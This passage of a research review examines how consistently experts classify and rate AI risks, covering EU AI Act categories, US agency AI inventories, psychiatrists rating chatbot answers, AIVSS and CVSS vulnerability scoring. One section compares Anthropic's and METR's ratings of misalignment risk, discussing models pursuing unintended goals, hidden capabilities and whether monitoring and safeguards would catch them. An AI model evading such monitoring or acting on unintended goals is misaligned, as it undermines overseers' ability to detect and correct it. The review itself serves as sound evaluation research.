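Some alphas in the same study are near zero, but they come from a different task and do not measure agreement on risk categories. In that task, the experts scored 37 of the software-generated requirements from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and answered yes or no to whether each requirement was specific to the system.

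| Criterion | Alpha | Pairs of experts on the same side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.13 | 91% |
| Completeness | −0.12 | 93% |
| Clarity | 0.16 | 93% |
| Specific to the system | 0.15 | 92% |

For the three scored criteria, the last column counts two experts as agreeing if both gave at least a 4 or both gave less than 4. Alpha uses the full scale, so a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement. For correctness, the experts gave 111 fives, 64 fours and nine lower scores, and nearly all the disagreement was between 4 and 5.

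The alphas fell below zero because some experts were consistently more generous. One gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two gave mostly 4s. If there had been only two experts, one who always gave 5 and one who always gave 4, their scores for the same requirement would always differ. Two scores drawn at random from all their scores would differ only about half the time. Alpha would therefore be close to −1, even though both experts thought every requirement was good.

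The 91% isn't strong evidence of agreement either. About 95% of the correctness scores were 4 or 5, and two experts scoring at random at that rate would land on the same side of the threshold 91% of the time. The sample contained hardly any bad requirements, so we can't tell from either figure whether the experts would have recognised one.

### Unclear rules

A much larger set of cases comes from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Liebl and Klein (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified 106 systems that companies use in areas such as marketing, logistics and human resources. They rated 19 (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. They could not say whether the remaining 42 (40%) were high-risk.

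The 40% figure is the share of systems that one team marked "unclear", with one verdict per system, so it doesn't measure disagreement between people. If a second team had also marked those 42 systems unclear, the two teams would have agreed on all 42. Two teams could also each be confident about a system and choose different categories. Liebl and Klein listed "Do different people agree with each other?" among the questions they wanted the European institutions to take up.

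The figures still allow a rough estimate of how often assessors would agree if they had to decide. If two assessors agreed on all 63 clear cases and each flipped a coin for the 42 unclear ones, they would disagree on about 21 of 105 systems, excluding the possibly prohibited one. Percent agreement would be 80% and kappa about 0.58. Real assessors would probably agree more often than coin flips on the unclear cases, but they would also disagree about some of the supposedly clear ones.

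The unclear cases were spread very unevenly across departments. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and one was unclear, while 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. The results of a consistency study could therefore vary widely depending on which departments' systems it includes.

Many of the doubts concerned particular terms in the draft:

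- A bank screens payments for money laundering because the law requires it to. Is it acting on behalf of a law enforcement authority?
- A camera on a bridge films passing trains and AI looks for damage. The AI is not part of the train, but people could get hurt if it misses something. Is it a safety component?
- A truck driver receives route suggestions from an AI system. Has the system allocated a task to a worker, or only made a recommendation?
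- An AI system controls a plant's energy supply, but a backup takes over if it fails. Does the backup mean that the AI is no longer a safety component?

For other systems, the team lacked information. A provider could get that information by looking at its own product, but two providers with complete information could still disagree about the bank.

There is one hint of disagreement between groups of people. Liebl and Klein expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt, to be safe, but their discussions with the European institutions indicated that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower category. The wording of the law also changed during the study. The team classified a system that detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's 2021 draft, assuming that the organisation helps to generate or distribute electricity. They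 noted that the system would not be high-risk under the Council's 2022 version.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a later study by a sister organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, found far fewer unclear cases. The researchers could not classify 69 (11%) of the 628 German AI startups it covers. They classified 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk, 26.3% as subject to transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk.

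The fall from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the final Act is clearer than the draft. The researchers rated each startup by its riskiest product, so a startup with one plainly high-risk product could count as clear even if its other products were hard to classify. They also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which may be the hardest part of the classification, because the Commission had not yet issued guidance on them. Each label started as a vote among five language models, with ties going to the lower category.

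Two experienced reviewers then checked the labels independently and discussed any that either of them rejected. The institute did not publish how often the two agreed before discussion, which would have been the largest measurement of its kind. The models' vote matched 89.6% of the final labels, but this probably overstates the models' accuracy, since the reviewers saw the vote before deciding. Nearly all the corrections took startups out of the high-risk category. The reviewers moved 55 out, 49 of them to low-risk, and moved none in.

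Some of the 69 startups remained unclassified because the category depended on how a customer would use the product. The institute gives the example of battery analytics, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure but may not be otherwise. Similarly, shift-planning software might be low-risk if it schedules staff according to the expected number of customers, and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Two assessors who read the same product page could easily make different assumptions about what the product does.

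### Compliance instead of category

Legal assessors have agreed more on the related question of whether a system already classed as high-risk meets the Act's requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act.

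The six assessors were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, and all listed regulation as a specialism. After a training session on the Act, they scored the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply with the article) to 5 (very likely). Three assessors scored each excerpt, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

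Two assessors accounted for much of the disagreement. On a five-point scale, one scored about 0.9 points too low on average and the other 0.6 points too high. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786, slightly below the 0.800 that Krippendorff recommends for most purposes. The researchers kept everyone's scores in their main analysis because removing people after seeing their answers can easily inflate agreement. A provider that hires a single lawyer has no way of knowing whether that lawyer is an outlier.

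Differences in how strict the assessors were don't explain all of the disagreement. The largest disagreement was over how a credit-scoring system should score on the risk management article, for which the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. On average, assessors disagreed most about the articles on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Assessors could tick a box when a score was difficult to assign, but few did, so the box would have been a poor predictor of where they would disagree.

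An alpha of 0.651 is about twice what Hanif and colleagues' participants reached unaided on obvious cases. Training, fuller descriptions and having to consider only one article at a time may have helped. The sample certainly helped, because the researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations, and the assessors used the whole scale, with 56 ones and 111 fives among 360 scores. In the study of generated requirements, almost everything scored 4 or 5, and alpha was very low. The difference between the two results reflects the mix of cases more than the relative skill of lawyers and ethicists.

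Assessors can also agree fairly well when they sort the Act's requirements rather than AI systems. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four assessors independently sorted 87 requirements into three kinds. The overall Fleiss's kappas reached the study's threshold of 0.61 for "substantial" agreement, although some pairs of assessors fell short of it. The assessors agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about requirements where they had to identify a risk specific to AI.

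### Government inventories

Real classifications under the AI Act are still a year away, but US federal agencies already label their AI systems and publish the results. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If two agencies gave the same product different labels for the same use, that would be good evidence that assessors disagree in practice.

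There seems to be no well-documented case of people putting the same AI system in different legal categories. In the closest example, two agencies agreed. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection both list Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records, as high-impact. However, both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, so they may not have decided independently.

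There is better evidence on whether an agency keeps the same label from one year to the next. In 2024 the equivalent labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traced 272 uses with these labels into the 2025 inventory and found that 44 (16%) were no longer in the top category. For most of these, the agency gave no reason or a template sentence. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched the inventories separately and found a similar pattern. In its matching, 175 uses kept the label, 32 lost it and eight gained it, which gives a positive agreement of about 90% between the two years.

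This figure looks high next to the alphas above, but an agency can copy last year's answer, so the figure measures how stable the records are more than how consistent the judgement is. It's also unclear how much of the change came from the rules. Brookings treats the 2025 definition as narrower, while FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes the two definitions as relatively similar.

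Homeland Security's 2026 revisions avoid that problem because the definition stayed the same between its January and July inventories. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had downgraded a few uses and upgraded one. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading an identity app for travellers, and deleted its earlier answers about risk management. But agencies had been ordered to stop using high-impact systems by April if the systems lacked the required safeguards, so they had a motive to relabel systems even if their view of the risk hadn't changed.

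Part of the difficulty is the phrase "principal basis". In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, points out that AI often informs a human decision, which makes it hard to tell whether its output is the principal basis. Agencies decided that 110 uses the rules presumed to be high-impact were not, and many gave this phrase as the reason.

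Two entries show that agencies can label similar work differently. ICE gave the high-impact label to a tool that uses GPT-4 to score job applicants' CVs. The Department of Health and Human Services plans to have generative AI read scholarship essays and do the first round of scoring. FedScoop found that the department did not list this use as even presumed high-impact in 2025, although it had given it one of the top labels the year before. The products and decisions are different, so both labels could be correct, but an applicant who gets a low score might struggle to see why only one of the two tools needs extra safeguards.

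## Do experts agree on how severe or likely an AI harm is?

Agreement on the severity or likelihood of an AI harm ranges from almost none to very high, and most of the difference seems to come from the task. Three psychiatrists who rated the harmfulness of chatbot answers agreed hardly better than chance. Eight people who rated security threats to AI agents chose the same severity band 92% of the time, but their task was much narrower, and most of their ratings probably fell in a single band.

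### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answer 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or eating disorders. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with descriptions of every level in front of them and without knowing which model had written each answer.

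| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |

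Agreement was poor on all eight factors, each of which had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below the study's cutoff of 0.40. Only about 19% of the variation in severity ratings came from real differences between the answers.

Measured in points, the psychiatrists disagreed less about severity than these figures suggest. They disagreed most about the severity of Claude 4 Sonnet's answers, where their ratings were on average only 0.55 points from the mean of the three. If two of them give a 5 and the third gives a 4, that average distance is 0.44. The coefficients are low partly because the answers didn't differ much. One psychiatrist's ratings, for example, averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. The same problem affected the ethicists who scored generated requirements.

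The psychiatrists also hardly distinguished severity from likelihood. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. With ratings like these, a risk matrix that multiplies severity by likelihood would count one overall impression twice.

Disagreement was large on boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4.

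In later interviews, C explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that more practice would not resolve, and they worry that longer discussion would only produce conformity. It is partly a conflict of values, but the psychiatrists were also answering different questions. Instructions that stated whether a reminder was required would probably have removed most of the gap between their grades. Someone would still have to decide whether to require one, and C might still believe that a chatbot without a reminder is unsafe.

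The interviews revealed different clinical outlooks. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and C about whether the answer suited the user's culture and circumstances. Their ratings also differed in a consistent direction. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, a split too lopsided to be produced by random error.

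It's less clear that the psychiatrists' outlooks caused the difference. The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so strict ratings could reflect either the outlook or that person's habit of marking strictly. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently over time.

The researchers also describe the severity and likelihood scales inconsistently. They define 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interpret high scores on these two as more harm. C gave the highest scores on both. If high scores mean more harm, C was strict throughout, which the researchers take as a sign of a coherent outlook. If 5 is the best score, C was the strictest about boundaries but the most lenient about harm. The second reading seems more plausible, because under the first, C considered ordinary answers from commercial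 chatbots close to maximally harmful. Both readings give the same coefficients but explain them differently.

Averaged over all eight factors, the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60 points from the mean) than about answers to people with ADHD (0.46). This gap is probably real (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26 points) but small on a five-point scale. The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, although in their own figures disagreement was marginally higher for answers that reinforce hallucinations.

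### 272 experts and 24 risks

The psychiatrists had a specific text to judge, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about whole classes of harm, such as false information, power centralisation and AI-enabled weapons, over the five years to late 2030. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

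The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with each level defined for several kinds of harm. These are the upper three levels for deaths and money:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

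(On these definitions, a loss of $50 billion has no level.)

Experts spread their probability over the severity scale, so an expert could give a risk a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming that organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the risks with the greatest expected severity, dangerous capabilities had the highest average probability of catastrophe, at 21.5%. The figure for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, was 16.6%. Both risks had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, so a single severity score would have concealed this difference. The difference is uncertain, however, because the intervals for the two probabilities overlap.

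These averages don't measure agreement. A panel average of 21.5% could come from experts who all chose something near 21.5%, or from a panel where about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% doesn't measure agreement either, because it describes the uncertainty of the average and shrinks as the panel grows, however much its members disagree.

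The width of the interval gives a rough estimate of how much the experts' ratings varied. The usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points if 50 experts rated the risk, and a larger one if more did. Many experts must therefore have been far from the average, even after reading each other's reasons.

Saeri and colleagues note that the panel gave substantial probability to both the middle and the top of the scale, and suggest that experts were less certain about how large the harm would be than about whether it would occur. That may be right, but the pooled distribution could look the same if the experts were individually confident and split into two camps.

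Experts have the most room to disagree about catastrophic outcomes. Fraud and discrimination by AI systems already leave records that an assessor can count, and ratings of past AI incidents, whether by people or language models, are based on real events. No AI catastrophe on this scale has been recorded, so experts have to imagine how one would happen. The researchers acknowledge that two experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the same threshold.

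The experts may also have pictured different thresholds. A harm reaches the top level if it causes a $100 billion loss, which one very bad software failure might do, or a million deaths. An expert thinking mainly about money could answer 30% and one thinking mainly about deaths 3%, even if they expect the same events. Dividing one threshold by the other gives $100,000 per death, far below the value that US regulators put on preventing one, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. The researchers suspect that authoritarian lock-in, which is also on the top level, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

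None of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems themselves, so experts were instructed to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than how much they thought the risk mattered.

### Eight assessors and 25 security threats

The highest agreement comes from a test of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates the severity of security weaknesses in AI agents and builds on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) had one person score threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments, then checked whether eight others assigned the same severity bands.

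An assessor first answers 11 CVSS questions about a threat, which give a base score from 0 to 10. The assessor then rates ten factors specific to AI agents, such as autonomy, memory and use of tools, as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or fully present (1). The score is roughly the average of the two totals:

AIVSS = 0.97 × (CVSS score + sum of the ten factors) / 2

The 0.97 is a small discount the researchers applied to every threat because they were assessing demonstrations, not attacks seen in real use. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and anything above that "critical".

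The eight assessors came from universities and industry and worked independently, after two practice examples that didn't count. All eight rated the same five threats. The researchers split another 20 threats into two batches of ten, and four assessors rated each batch, which makes 120 ratings of 25 threats. Pairs of assessors chose the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original assessor's band.

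The assessors only answered the 21 questions, and the researchers used the answers to calculate the scores and the bands that these percentages describe. The published agreement figures don't cover the answers themselves, which could differ a great deal without changing the band. For example, two assessors could give a threat the same CVSS score of 7.0 but disagree by half a step on every one of the ten factors, for totals of 2 and 7. The final scores would be 4.4 and 6.8, which are both "medium".

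Near a cut-off, a small change in one factor can change the category. In the researchers' worked example, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.3 and factors that add up to 6.5 gets a result of 7.2, or "high". If an assessor lowers a single factor by half a step, the result falls to 6.9, or "medium". The test deliberately included threats near this cut-off, so its high agreement does not come only from easy cases.

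The ratings were probably spread very unevenly across the bands. Aviv and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.802 with quadratic weights. If every disagreement was by one band, this alpha and the 92.3% imply that about three quarters of the ratings fell in one band. That band was presumably "medium", since only eight of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reached "high" and none was "critical".

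Two assessors who randomly labelled three quarters of the threats "medium" and the rest "high" would agree about 63% of the time. The real assessors agreed much more often, and their alpha of 0.80 just meets Krippendorff's usual standard. But with only 25 threats, the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true value could easily be below that standard.

The alpha is a better guide than the study's main test, which was much easier to pass. The researchers predicted a lower bound of at least 0.61 for Gwet's AC2 and found one of 0.963, with an estimate of 0.984. But with quadratic weights and four bands, ratings one band apart get 89% of the credit for a match, and the two random assessors above would get an AC2 of about 0.93. The researchers point out the generous credit for near misses and say that 0.61 is not a validated cut-off for AC2.

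Even so, these assessors agreed much more than the psychiatrists, probably because their questions were easier to answer consistently. Many CVSS questions concern facts about an attack, such as whether it needs a user to do something, and the researchers fixed the system's architecture for each threat so that everyone assessed the same situation. The psychiatrists had to imagine the situation themselves. B remarked that the same answer might suit one patient and harm another, and that two assessors might imagine different patients. Practice can't explain the difference, because the psychiatrists had 90 minutes of it and the security assessors had two examples.

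AIVSS also leaves out most of what the Delphi experts had to estimate. Its assessors didn't have to predict how often criminals would exploit a weakness or how many people would lose money, and the researchers themselves set the only adjustment for real-world attacks. High agreement on this kind of severity is useful for deciding which weakness to fix first, but much less useful to a regulator estimating how much harm to expect.

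### Anthropic and METR rate the same models

Developers of frontier models rarely get a public second opinion on their risk ratings. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a risk report in August 2026 that covers its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on goals nobody intended, as "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous report rated it "very low". Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating, so even a single assessor can be unsure which of two adjacent ratings to give.

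METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low. A consistency study would record this as a match.

The two ratings were based on different reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several claims together: that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and found the report's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment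 confidently. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, to be inclined to, and to get past the safeguards. A developer and an evaluator could estimate the chances like this:

| | Developer | Evaluator |
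|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 50% | 1% |
| A capable model is inclined to cause harm | 2% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Risk from the current model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk from a successor that is certainly capable enough | 0.2% | 10% |

Both assessors put the current model's risk at 0.1%, and both would presumably label it "low", but their estimates for a more capable model differ by a factor of 50. A rating based on what a model can't do stops being valid as soon as the model improves, while one based on sound safeguards might last longer. Readers can't tell from the label "low" which kind of rating it is.

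The rating also doesn't show that METR's reviewers were not confident their methods would have detected a higher risk. The two ratings were not independent either. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and knew its rating before forming their own, and an assessor who starts from someone else's evidence and answer is more likely to reach the same rating. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

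METR and Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research, which arises if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for this risk. Anthropic's August report rated it "low". METR had far more access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the August report had understated how much research was accelerating.

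Anthropic and METR largely agreed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but differed over how to describe it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, the company put its central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions fit a speed-up of 1.97, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them.

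METR was fairly uncertain about its own estimate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the choice of benchmark analysis alone moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

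METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A third assessor could not easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

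## How consistently do security analysts score the same vulnerability?

Security analysts often disagree about how severe a software flaw is, and many also disagree with their own earlier ratings. When 59 professionals each re-rated two flaws after nine months, 43% of the new ratings fell in a different severity band from the first. They were using CVSS, in which analysts answer narrow technical questions and a formula calculates the score.

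### How eight answers become a score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams. In version 3.1, which came out in 2019, the analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives nearly every answer a fixed value:

| Question | Answers and values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can someone attack? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
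| Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction: must another person do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope: can the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged or changed (no value) |
| Confidentiality: how much secret data can leak? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
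| Integrity: how much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability: how badly can the attack disrupt the service? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope decides which version of the formula applies. It is "changed" if, for example, malicious code can break out of a web browser's protected area and take over the computer. If scope is unchanged, the formula is:

B = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

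Impact = 6.42 × B

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

Score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the score is zero and the severity is "none". Higher scores are low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0, the same four bands AIVSS uses for AI agents.

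Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw, without an account or anyone's help, and take complete control of a system. The impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and the exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8, which is rated critical. If a user must first open a file, the last exploitability factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers the total score to 8.8 and the rating to high.

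A second analyst might agree about the user but think the attack crosses a security boundary, which means the scope is changed. Impact is then 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08. Low and high privileges count for 0.68 and 0.50. The score is now 9.6, so the flaw is critical again.

CVSS's maintainers sorted real flaws into severity levels, and contractors got these constants by fitting an equation to the results, not from a theory of risk. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the equation fits. Twelve of the maintainers compared 66 common combinations of answers, which together cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, and their judgements were merged by vote. The official scores differed from a set of scores fully consistent with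 the merged judgements by only 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40.

This is good evidence that the formula reflects the maintainers' pooled opinion. It doesn't show that analysts agree about flaws, because the maintainers started from completed answers and never had to work out the answers from a description. Two analysts who give the same eight answers always get the same score, so disagreement about the score has to come from the answers. (FIRST even tells programmers how to round, because some software adds 0.1 and 0.2, gets a hair over 0.3, and would round it up to 0.4.)

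### 196 analysts and eight flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested the questions that analysts argue about most. To find them, they asked three experienced analysts what caused disputes at work, then had 18 others rate ten trial flaws and comment on the difficulties. The main difficulties were in rating attack vector, user interaction and scope. The researchers then picked eight real flaws that raise these difficulties and cover the top three entries in a 2022 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

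The 196 participants all used CVSS at the time, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, and about half called themselves advanced or expert users. Each of them rated four flaws in random order. Two of the eight were minor weaknesses with no official answer in the study. The other six were:

- a booby-trapped PDF that attacks Adobe Acrobat
- a booby-trapped PDF that attacks the Chrome browser
- banking apps that don't check security certificates, so an attacker can pose as the bank's server
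- "reflected" cross-site scripting, in which a victim clicks a crafted link that runs the attacker's code in the victim's browser
- "stored" cross-site scripting, in which the code sits on a web page and runs for every visitor
- SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands to a database through a web form

The table shows how many participants chose the official answer to each disputed question. The last column shows the score the formula gives if an analyst chooses the main alternative to that answer and otherwise follows the official record.

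| Flaw | Question | Official answer | Chose it | Official score | Score with rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobat | Attack vector | Local | about 60% | 7.8, high | 8.8, high |
| Chrome | Attack vector | Network | about 70% | 8.8, high | 7.8, high |
| Banking apps | Attack vector | Network | about 60% | 7.4, high | 6.8, medium |
| Reflected scripting | User interaction | Required | 76% | 6.1, medium | 7.2, high |
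| Stored scripting | User interaction | Required | 58% | 5.4, medium | 6.4, medium |
| Reflected scripting | Scope | Changed | about 40% | 6.1, medium | 5.4, medium |
| Stored scripting | Scope | Changed | about 40% | 5.4, medium | 4.6, medium |
| SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% | 7.2, high | 9.1, critical |
| Acrobat | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% | 7.8, high | 8.6, high |
| Chrome | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% | 8.8, high | 9.6, critical |

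A 60–40 split on a question with two answers is close to the least agreement possible. Two participants picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone answered by coin flip. On the question with the most agreement, whether reflected scripting needs a user's help, a random pair would agree only about 64% of the time.

The two PDF attacks look almost identical, but their official answers differ. Acrobat opens a file that is already on the computer, so that attack counts as local. Chrome can load the file straight from the network, so that attack counts as network. An analyst who thinks mainly about how the file travelled will answer "network" for both, and one who thinks about where the code runs will answer "local" for both. The guidance that separates the two cases is spread over more than one document.

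Analysts disagree about whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction. It does in FIRST's examples, but 42% of participants didn't score the stored attack that way.

Scope was the least consistent of the three. About 60% of participants answered "unchanged" for every flaw, including the two where the official answer is "changed". One participant reported never having scored a change of scope, and another compared asking ten people about it to "10 coin tosses". Some of those who got the other three flaws right were probably just giving their usual answer.

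For the SQL injection flaw, the answer to the scope question alone can move the score between 7.2 and 9.1. If everyone had given the official answer to the other seven questions, about 60% would have rated the flaw high and 40% critical.

Disagreements can also cancel out in the final score. For the stored scripting flaw, an analyst who answers "required" and "changed" gets 5.4, and so does one who answers "none" and "unchanged". A study that compared only their scores would count this as perfect agreement.

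Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected from random answers. It was below 0.1 for scope on all five flaws, but 0.75 for the attack vector of the banking apps, a value the researchers call moderate. Like weighted kappa, the coefficient counts near misses as partial agreement. The two most common answers for the banking apps, "network" and "adjacent network", are next to each other on the scale, but choosing the second instead of the first lowers the flaw's severity from high to medium.

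These splits are probably larger than an average CVSS question would produce, because the researchers looked for disputed questions and gave participants only a short description of each flaw. An analyst at work usually knows the software or can ask someone who does. But analysts may also disagree on the other five questions. The researchers left those out because the answers depend heavily on details that a short description omits, and analysts at different companies could well assume different details. In a separate quiz on the rules, 57% of participants thought that the availability question covers access to data as well as the running of the service. Under FIRST's guide, it covers only the service.

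### The same analysts nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants rated four more flaws. Two of the four were new to them, and the other two were flaws they had rated the previous winter. The 68% that Wunder and colleagues report is the share of people who changed the severity band of at least one of those two. It isn't the share of ratings that changed, which is lower:

| Flaw | People who re-rated it | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
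|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Cookie lacks a protective setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed band, so self-consistency was 57%. If each rating had the change rate in the table and changes were independent, about 68% of people would change at least one, which closely matches the share who did. So there is no sign that a few erratic analysts caused most of the changes.

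Nearly as many ratings went down as up, so there is also no sign of a general shift in opinion. Some participants may have learned something between ratings and corrected a mistake, but widespread learning would probably have moved the ratings for a given flaw in one direction.

Self-consistency on ordinary flaws is probably higher than 57%. For the follow-up, the researchers chose the scripting flaw and the PDF flaw that had divided people more the first time, and the other two are weaknesses that some analysts wouldn't score at all. The participants were also a small group of volunteers.

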